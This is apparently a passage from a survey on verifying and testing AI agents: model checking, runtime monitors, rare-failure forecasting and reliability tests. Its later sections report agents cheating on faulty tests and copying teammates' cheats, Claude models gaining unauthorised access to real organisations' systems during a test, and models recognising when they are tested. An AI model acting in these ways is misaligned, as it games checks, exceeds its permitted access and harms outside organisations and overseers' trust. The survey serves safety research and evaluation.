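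### What the results assume

The method assumes that the policy has no memory, so it always picks the same action in the same state. Most language-model agents see a record of their earlier actions. An agent that sees its last 20 moves, with four possible moves each time, could have about 10^12 different histories in a single cell of the grid. The model would need a separate state for every history that can occur. If the verifier leaves the histories out, the proof doesn't cover an agent that behaves well at first and badly after a long conversation.

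Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, so that each prompt always produced the same reply. In normal use, a language model often picks its words at random. Suppose it outputs "brake" 99 times out of 100 and "accelerate" once. If the fixed seed happens to give "brake", the model being checked leaves out the acceleration. Without the fixed seed, the cart would have a 30 per cent chance of accelerating at least once in 36 such decisions.

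*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extended the method to policies that choose actions at random. An earlier approach always took the most probable action, which would also hide the acceleration. Gross and colleagues could not use the extension because the software that ran their language models did not output word probabilities.

The result also depends on the programs around the language model. The taxi's prompt contained its position and fuel but not whether it had a passenger. The Markov decision process still tracked the passenger, so the calculation was correct, but it applies only to a language model that receives this prompt. When a reply contained no valid action, the tool used a default one. DeepSeek-R1 gave two faulty replies in the taxi task, which had only six reachable states. The finding that the taxi never runs out of fuel may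 therefore depend partly on the default, and may not hold for the same language model with a different one.

Finally, the method needs a reply for every reachable state. Llama took about a second per state on the trading task. At that speed, checking a model with 10^10 states, like those of the Bluetooth protocol, could take over 300 years. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

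### Small networks written by large ones

One way to avoid this problem is to have a language model write a small policy once and then check that policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two language models the code of a Markov decision process and asked them to write every weight of a much smaller neural network, without any training.

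This is possible because a few neurons can express a rule exactly. For a cart at a whole-number distance d from a wall, ReLU(d − 6) − ReLU(d − 7) is 1 if d is 7 or more and 0 otherwise. Adding this difference, multiplied by a large weight, to the "go faster" output makes the cart speed up only when it is at least 7 from the wall.

In 18 runs on Frozen Lake, a trading task and a taxi task with two jobs to complete, the first accepted network always achieved the best possible probability of success. Storm checked each network on models with up to 14,551 states. This result is much better than the one from 2025, but the language models had a different task and were given the full rules. Gross acknowledges that the language models may also have seen these well-known problems in training.

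Gross then checked the six taxi networks, unchanged, on a version with three jobs and 16,496 states. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check could not have revealed the fault in those two because it stopped once the taxi finished its second job.

The experiments also show that the usual measure of accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Two networks picked an optimal action in only 39 per cent of states but always completed both jobs, because their mistakes did not affect any run from the initial state. In another test, the taxi had to finish without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement at 37.9 per cent accuracy but violated it on every run after a round of corrections raised its accuracy to 98.4 per cent. The language model repaired the network after receiving Storm's result.

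### Asking about a group of states

Even a policy with a small network can reach too many states to check each one with a separate query. Policy predicate abstraction merges states, using the method that Graf and Saidi introduced in 1997. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group states that agree on a list of predicates, such as d ≥ 7. For two groups A and B and an action, a solver checks whether A contains a state where the network picks the action and the action leads to B. If it does, the small model gets a transition from A to B.

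Ordinary predicate abstraction would include the transition even if the network never picked that action. The new version leaves it out but keeps every step the policy can take, so it over-approximates the closed loop and a "safe" verdict is sound.

The solver is slow because its formula has to describe every neuron. Vinzent and colleagues therefore treated whole-number variables as continuous at first, which let them use Marabou, the solver that Amir and colleagues used on the Turtlebot policies. If this version of the formula has no solution, the transition is impossible. If the solver finds a solution with a fractional value, such as d = 4.5, the program searches again, once with d at most 4 and once with d at least 5. Without such shortcuts, the method almost never finished.

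They tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks without putting too many on the table. The results depended heavily on the predicates, which they chose by hand. For the blocks, they could prove the policies safe once the predicates covered everything except the cost of each move. For the Racetrack game, they could prove nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which left no abstraction. Listing the states the policy could reach took less than a second for Racetrack, but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

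Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates with a refinement loop. The loop must handle a kind of false alarm that ordinary programs don't cause. Suppose the small model groups together the states with d from 4 to 6. A cart enters this group only at d = 4, where the network brakes, but the network would accelerate at d = 6. The small model then contains a crash in which the cart accelerates, although the real cart would brake. The loop compares the state the cart really reaches with the state in which the network accelerates, and adds the predicate d < 6 to separate them.

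The most successful version, given up to 12 hours per policy, proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found real errors in six, and reached no verdict on the other seven. None of the general-purpose methods tried for comparison proved any policy safe. The slowest proof, for a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles and a network of 128 hidden neurons, took almost 12 hours. The method usually stopped working at around 80 predicates.

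These proofs leave out two things that matter for a robot. If the network picks an action that is impossible in the current state, the run ends and can't reach an unsafe state afterwards, so a policy that gets stuck counts as safe. The method also treats a random failure as something that may happen at any time. In Racetrack, where a change of speed can fail, every change might fail, and a crash would always be possible. Vinzent and colleagues therefore removed these failures from the game, which also removed the danger they cause.

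The obvious remedy is to include probabilities in the model. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates bounds on the probability that a network picks each action within a group of states. If the probability of braking ranges from 90 to 99 per cent across a group, for example, the model allows every value in that range. The method follows the policy for a fixed number of steps. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026), Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended their refinement loop to decide whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit.

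None of this yet applies to large language models. Policy predicate abstraction requires a formal model of the task and access to the network's weights, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). The computation that solver-based checks need in the worst case also grows exponentially with the size of the network, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026).

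### Models learned from an agent's logs

An office in which an agent reads files and sends emails has no ready-made formal model, so several groups have built one from records of what agents did. They group the recorded situations into a few states, count how often each state follows another, and use those frequencies as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. A runtime monitor then looks up the agent's current state in the chain and intervenes if the chance of a future violation is too high.

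Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended for more than ten minutes. Each state in the model records facts such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of them it turned the stove on in the next step, a probability of 16.85 per cent. If the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the language model's prompt. In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the robot completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Stopping the robot instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the robot completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

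As in the Markov chain for the aircraft that steers by camera, a step that never occurred in the records would have probability zero. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every step that makes sense. Suppose the robot visited a state 184 times, and three steps make sense from there, one of which never occurred. That step gets a probability of 1/187 instead of zero. An engineer decides which steps make sense, so a danger that the engineer wrongly rules out still has probability zero.

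Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how many observations guarantee an accurate model. They tested their method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, and found that a term in the formula was between 10^7 and 10^8. The formula squares this term, so it requires more than 10^14 visits to each state. At ten observations a second, that would take over 300,000 years. They therefore used a weaker guarantee for driving and went back to plain fractions, which give probability zero to any step that was never observed. They had only 30 recorded runs per scenario, too few even for the weaker guarantee.

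The monitor could still be useful. At its most lenient setting, it gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. But it can't distinguish situations in which all its predicates have the same values. If no predicate mentions the road surface, the model gives a car the same chance of stopping on a wet road as on a dry one.

### When reading and sending add up to a leak

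An agent that reads a confidential file and later sends an email may leak data even if each step looks harmless. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts such leaks with a Markov chain built from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each state one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading sensitive data and using the network in a way that can't be undone counts as a violation.

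The states record that the agent sent an email but not what the email contained, so an agent that removed all the customers' names before sending a summary counts as having leaked them. The rules can also hide a leak. If the agent emails a document labelled "internal" instead of "sensitive", the risk level never rises above "mild", whatever the document contains.

Merging different kinds of task also distorted the probabilities. In the combined model, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, but one at the much higher "critical" level had only a 30 per cent chance. The "mild" level was common in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while "critical" states occurred in every kind of task. When Dhodapkar and Pishori built a separate model for each kind of task, the risk rose with the level.

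Their monitor detected 36 of 38 violations in the test runs and raised false alarms in four of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. However, a much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling task and no others, would have done about as well as the monitor. Across all 357 runs, it would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12 per cent). The test runs had about the same mix. The results therefore don't show that using the Markov chain was much better than knowing only the type of task.

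Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from their model's design, in which risk levels never fall and there is no state for a finished task. They acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and that only 3 or 4 per cent of the runs on technical tasks ended in a violation.

A Markov chain also assumes that only the current state affects the next one. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this assumption and found it false. Predictions of the next level were correct 75 per cent of the time when based on the current level alone and 84 per cent when based on the last three. A monitor that used one extra level made the same number of detections and false alarms as the original, perhaps because the type of task already determined most of the monitor's verdicts.

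*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct an agent's states from its logs without choosing levels of risk in advance. The logs contain between 6 and 42 kinds of action, such as searching, editing and running code. In customer-service tasks, one reconstructed machine fitted the logs of four different language models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape an agent's routine more than the language model does. A machine that fits the logs allows everything the agents did, but the agents may still do something that isn't in the logs. Two agents with the same routine can also make very different edits.

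### Understanding a network as a way to shorten a proof

All these methods simplify the agent's world or treat the policy as a black box. Another approach is to simplify the network itself by working out how it computes its answer. Jason Gross (not the Gross of the taxi networks) and colleagues tried this in 2024 in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to reconstruct a network's learned procedure from its weights.

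Their networks were small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and had to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. A program can run the network on all of them to get its exact accuracy, but the resulting proof is very long. Checking every input soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

The researchers found that the networks give most weight to the largest number and then copy it to the output. A proof can use this by checking, in outline, how much more weight the larger number in each pair gets and whether the network copies each number correctly. There are only 2,016 pairs, so this takes far less work than running the network on every input. The proof has to use the worst case for everything it doesn't check, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the network actually has.

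The researchers compared many such proofs and found that the shorter ones relied on more understanding of the network. The more faithfully a proof's explanation matched the network, the closer the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights that follow no pattern. A short proof can't account for how these errors cancel out, so it must add up the worst case for each, and the total can become too large for the proof to be useful. A larger network has many more places for such errors.

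Even a successful proof of this kind guarantees only average accuracy. If it showed that a network is right on at least 98 per cent of the 16.8 million inputs, the network could still be wrong on about 335,000 of them, and the proof wouldn't identify which.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this kind of verification to much more powerful AI systems. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. Dalrymple designed a British government research programme, Safeguarded AI, around the idea.

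Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that no adequate model of the world is available. A proof about the physical world can only be as good as its model, and the dangers that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies. Nobody can describe these or measure their starting conditions precisely enough to prove that an action is safe. Smith made a similar argument about missile warnings in 1985, but people now want to use AI agents in settings much less predictable than a radar system's.

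The model doesn't have to be exact, because an over-approximation is enough. A collision proof, for example, doesn't require predicting how a pedestrian will move if the model allows every movement up to a top speed. But a model that allows too much makes every useful action look dangerous. Vinzent and colleagues had this problem even in Racetrack, a game whose rules they knew completely, and had to remove the failures. For an agent that can send emails, a model that allowed every possible reaction by the recipients would probably rule out sending any.

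Supporters also expect AI systems to do much of the writing of models and proofs, while people and simple programs check the results. Dennis Gross's experiments are a small example, since Storm reliably caught the language models' mistakes. But Storm could do so only because it had a Markov decision process that was correct by definition. If a language model had also written that process, Storm could not have found errors in it, and someone would have had to compare it with a real taxi to find them.

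The disagreement therefore depends on the task. For a vehicle in a warehouse, engineers can state how fast things move and how well brakes work, and a monitor can stop the vehicle when measurements don't fit the model. Dickson's objection is much stronger for an agent with access to the internet. Existing models of such agents come from a few hundred logged runs and can't distinguish an email that leaks a customer's data from one that doesn't.

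## 2024 to 2026: Judging large models by samples of their behaviour

Nobody can yet prove much about an agent with internet access, so developers mostly test it. They give the language model prompts or tasks, collect its replies and actions, and count how many break a rule. Like statistical model checking, such a behavioural test uses random runs to estimate how often failures occur. The test runs the real network, so nobody has to model it, any failure found is one the network actually produced, and the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the network's size.

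What a clean result shows is more limited. By the 3/n rule, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still give up to 300,000 harmful replies daily after a test of 10,000 replies without one. Even that limit holds only under four conditions:

- The test prompts come from the same mix of situations as the prompts in use.
- The runs are independent, so one failure doesn't make others more likely.
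- The test's surroundings, such as its files and websites, behave like the real ones.
- The language model acts the same way in a test as it does in use.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each reply was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Researchers can estimate this chance by sampling many replies to the same prompt. They can calculate the probability of one particular sentence directly from the model's output probabilities.

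Often, most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C / n^k

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test. They base this on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest of many random values grows with their number.

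Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the formula halves it again for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, predicting 10^−2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful replies, but its results would still predict a prompt that elicits one 10% of the time.

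Jones and colleagues tried this on versions of Claude, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

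Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with complete replies, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and was correct in 75 per cent of cases. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, whereas a day's use of a popular service would be a million times as large as a test of 1,000 prompts.

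The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why a small test can mislead even when this is true. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The worst prompts in the test are then only the worst of the harmless kinds, and the line fitted to them gives a wrong prediction for deployment.

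Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models.

They argue that a better formula can't solve this, because scores on common prompts may contain no information about rare ones. They therefore trained the language model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, measured the error in predicting results on the second from results on the first, and adjusted the model to reduce that error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that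 risk did. The approach presumably works only for dangers that resemble something in the large training set, so developers would still have to find rare prompts, but at an earlier stage.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They studied how often a random input would make a small transformer, with one, two or four layers, output a particular token (a word or part of one). To find the true probabilities, they ran each transformer on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods could use only 65,536 runs, in which such a token would almost never appear.

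One method, importance sampling, uses the network's gradients to favour inputs that make the token more likely. The other records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the token.

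Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that leads to a given output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

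Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety check. The method that recombines records tends to overestimate, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know for a full-sized language model.

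Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the network's internal activity. It was often more accurate than the recombination method, but the method that overestimates did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Their experiments used small transformers and single tokens, whereas an agent's harmful action usually takes many tokens.

Other researchers have worked with complete replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model gives a harmful reply by chance. It uses importance sampling, drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

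In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often a language model produces an extremely long reply, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. They needed only prompts and replies, so they could include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated the prompts with a formula that turns random numbers into tokens. They warn that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't show how often the behaviour would occur in use.

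According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a behaviour occurs in realistic conversations, but becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. Importance sampling and splitting can reach rarer failures, but they need a precisely defined source of prompts, and nobody has precisely defined what real users will type.

### Right once and right every time

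Most tests give a language model one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hides, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related ones.

The five best of 18 language models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly on repeated tries, the five models' average fell to 85.8 per cent. All five scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so they could find the right answers but did not do so reliably.

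A single-try score of 97 per cent can describe two different language models. One might always fail on the same 3 per cent of questions, while another has a 3 per cent chance of failing on any question. If each question gets four tries, the first model still answers 97 per cent of the questions correctly every time, but the second does so for only 89 per cent. An engineer could avoid giving the first model the questions it gets wrong, but the second could fail on any of them. If an agent has an independent 3 per cent chance of error at each step, it will fail more than half of all tasks with 23 steps.

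Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because a language model that miscounts mugs in one picture will probably miscount them in a similar picture. The researchers therefore resampled whole families of related questions when they calculated the margins of error, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Treating the 544 questions as independent would have made the results look more precise than they are.

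These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five language models had got wrong in four tries. The exam therefore contains more difficult cases than a random sample of easy questions would. It also relies heavily on pictures, which accounted for most of the errors. The drop from one try to repeated success is more informative than either score, because it shows that a model with a high average can still answer simple questions unreliably.

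### Agents that copy one another

The assumption of independence fails more seriously when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

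When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

If each of 16 agents has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 69 per cent. If the system accepts that cheat and lists it in the record, most of the team may cheat in the next round. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would expect about one cheat per round. All the agents have the same network and instructions, so they look as interchangeable as the robots in a symmetric swarm. But a model that gives each agent a fixed chance of cheating leaves out what the agents have seen.

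Rejecting the cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw these cheats in the record also cheated. A sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, also affected cheating. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only four of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated after Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

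Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when neighbours were also linked to one another (34 per cent against 26), but Vaid notes that the experiment could not reliably detect such a difference. Although the networks contained 3,072 agents in total, each network counts as only one observation when comparing network shapes.

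The size of the effect depends on the language model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all the agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work. They do show that even an accurate test of single agents can be a poor predictor of how a team will behave.

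### When the test world was real

A test environment can include parts of the real world that the testers meant to exclude, although the more usual worry is that it leaves something out. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes seven cybersecurity test runs in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

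Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. Running more of the same tests would not have helped, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of earlier runs and found no other incident as severe. Dividing the seven runs by 481 million gives a rate of about one in 69 million, but this is a poor measure of the danger because most of the recorded runs probably never combined an impossible task with an open connection and unclear permission. The chance of harm is the chance that such conditions arise multiplied by the chance that the agent then acts harmfully.

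To study the second factor, Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the agent in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer language models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated tester adjusted the situation to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are probably higher than they would be under fixed conditions. Anthropic doesn't know the first factor, which is how often the conditions occur in use.

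The simulation also can't show whether the same agent would have stopped if its surroundings had been real, because in every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had concluded, this time correctly, that they were at least partly fake. Edited versions of the original records provide some evidence. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It stopped in every rerun once the researchers added a clear statement that access was prohibited.

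That result is useful to engineers because it identifies an instruction that future tests and products should include. But it also shows how much a test result can depend on a single sentence, as in Vaid's experiment. Anthropic says that building tests that accurately represent how an AI system will behave in use is an open research problem.

### Language models that recognise a test

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six language models in its experiments distinguished internally between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

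If a language model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test can't reveal this, because every run is biased in the same way. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a source so broad that any real situation has some chance of appearing. A tester could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without guessing which situation would cause it. Such probabilities would be extremely small, and methods for estimating them have so far worked only on much simpler behaviour.

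Developers can also keep sampling after release, when the prompts, environment and behaviour are all real. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' prompts to measure how close the language model is to a serious failure. This could give developers time to act if the risk rises gradually, but it would give no warning if the first prompt of a new kind can already cause harm.
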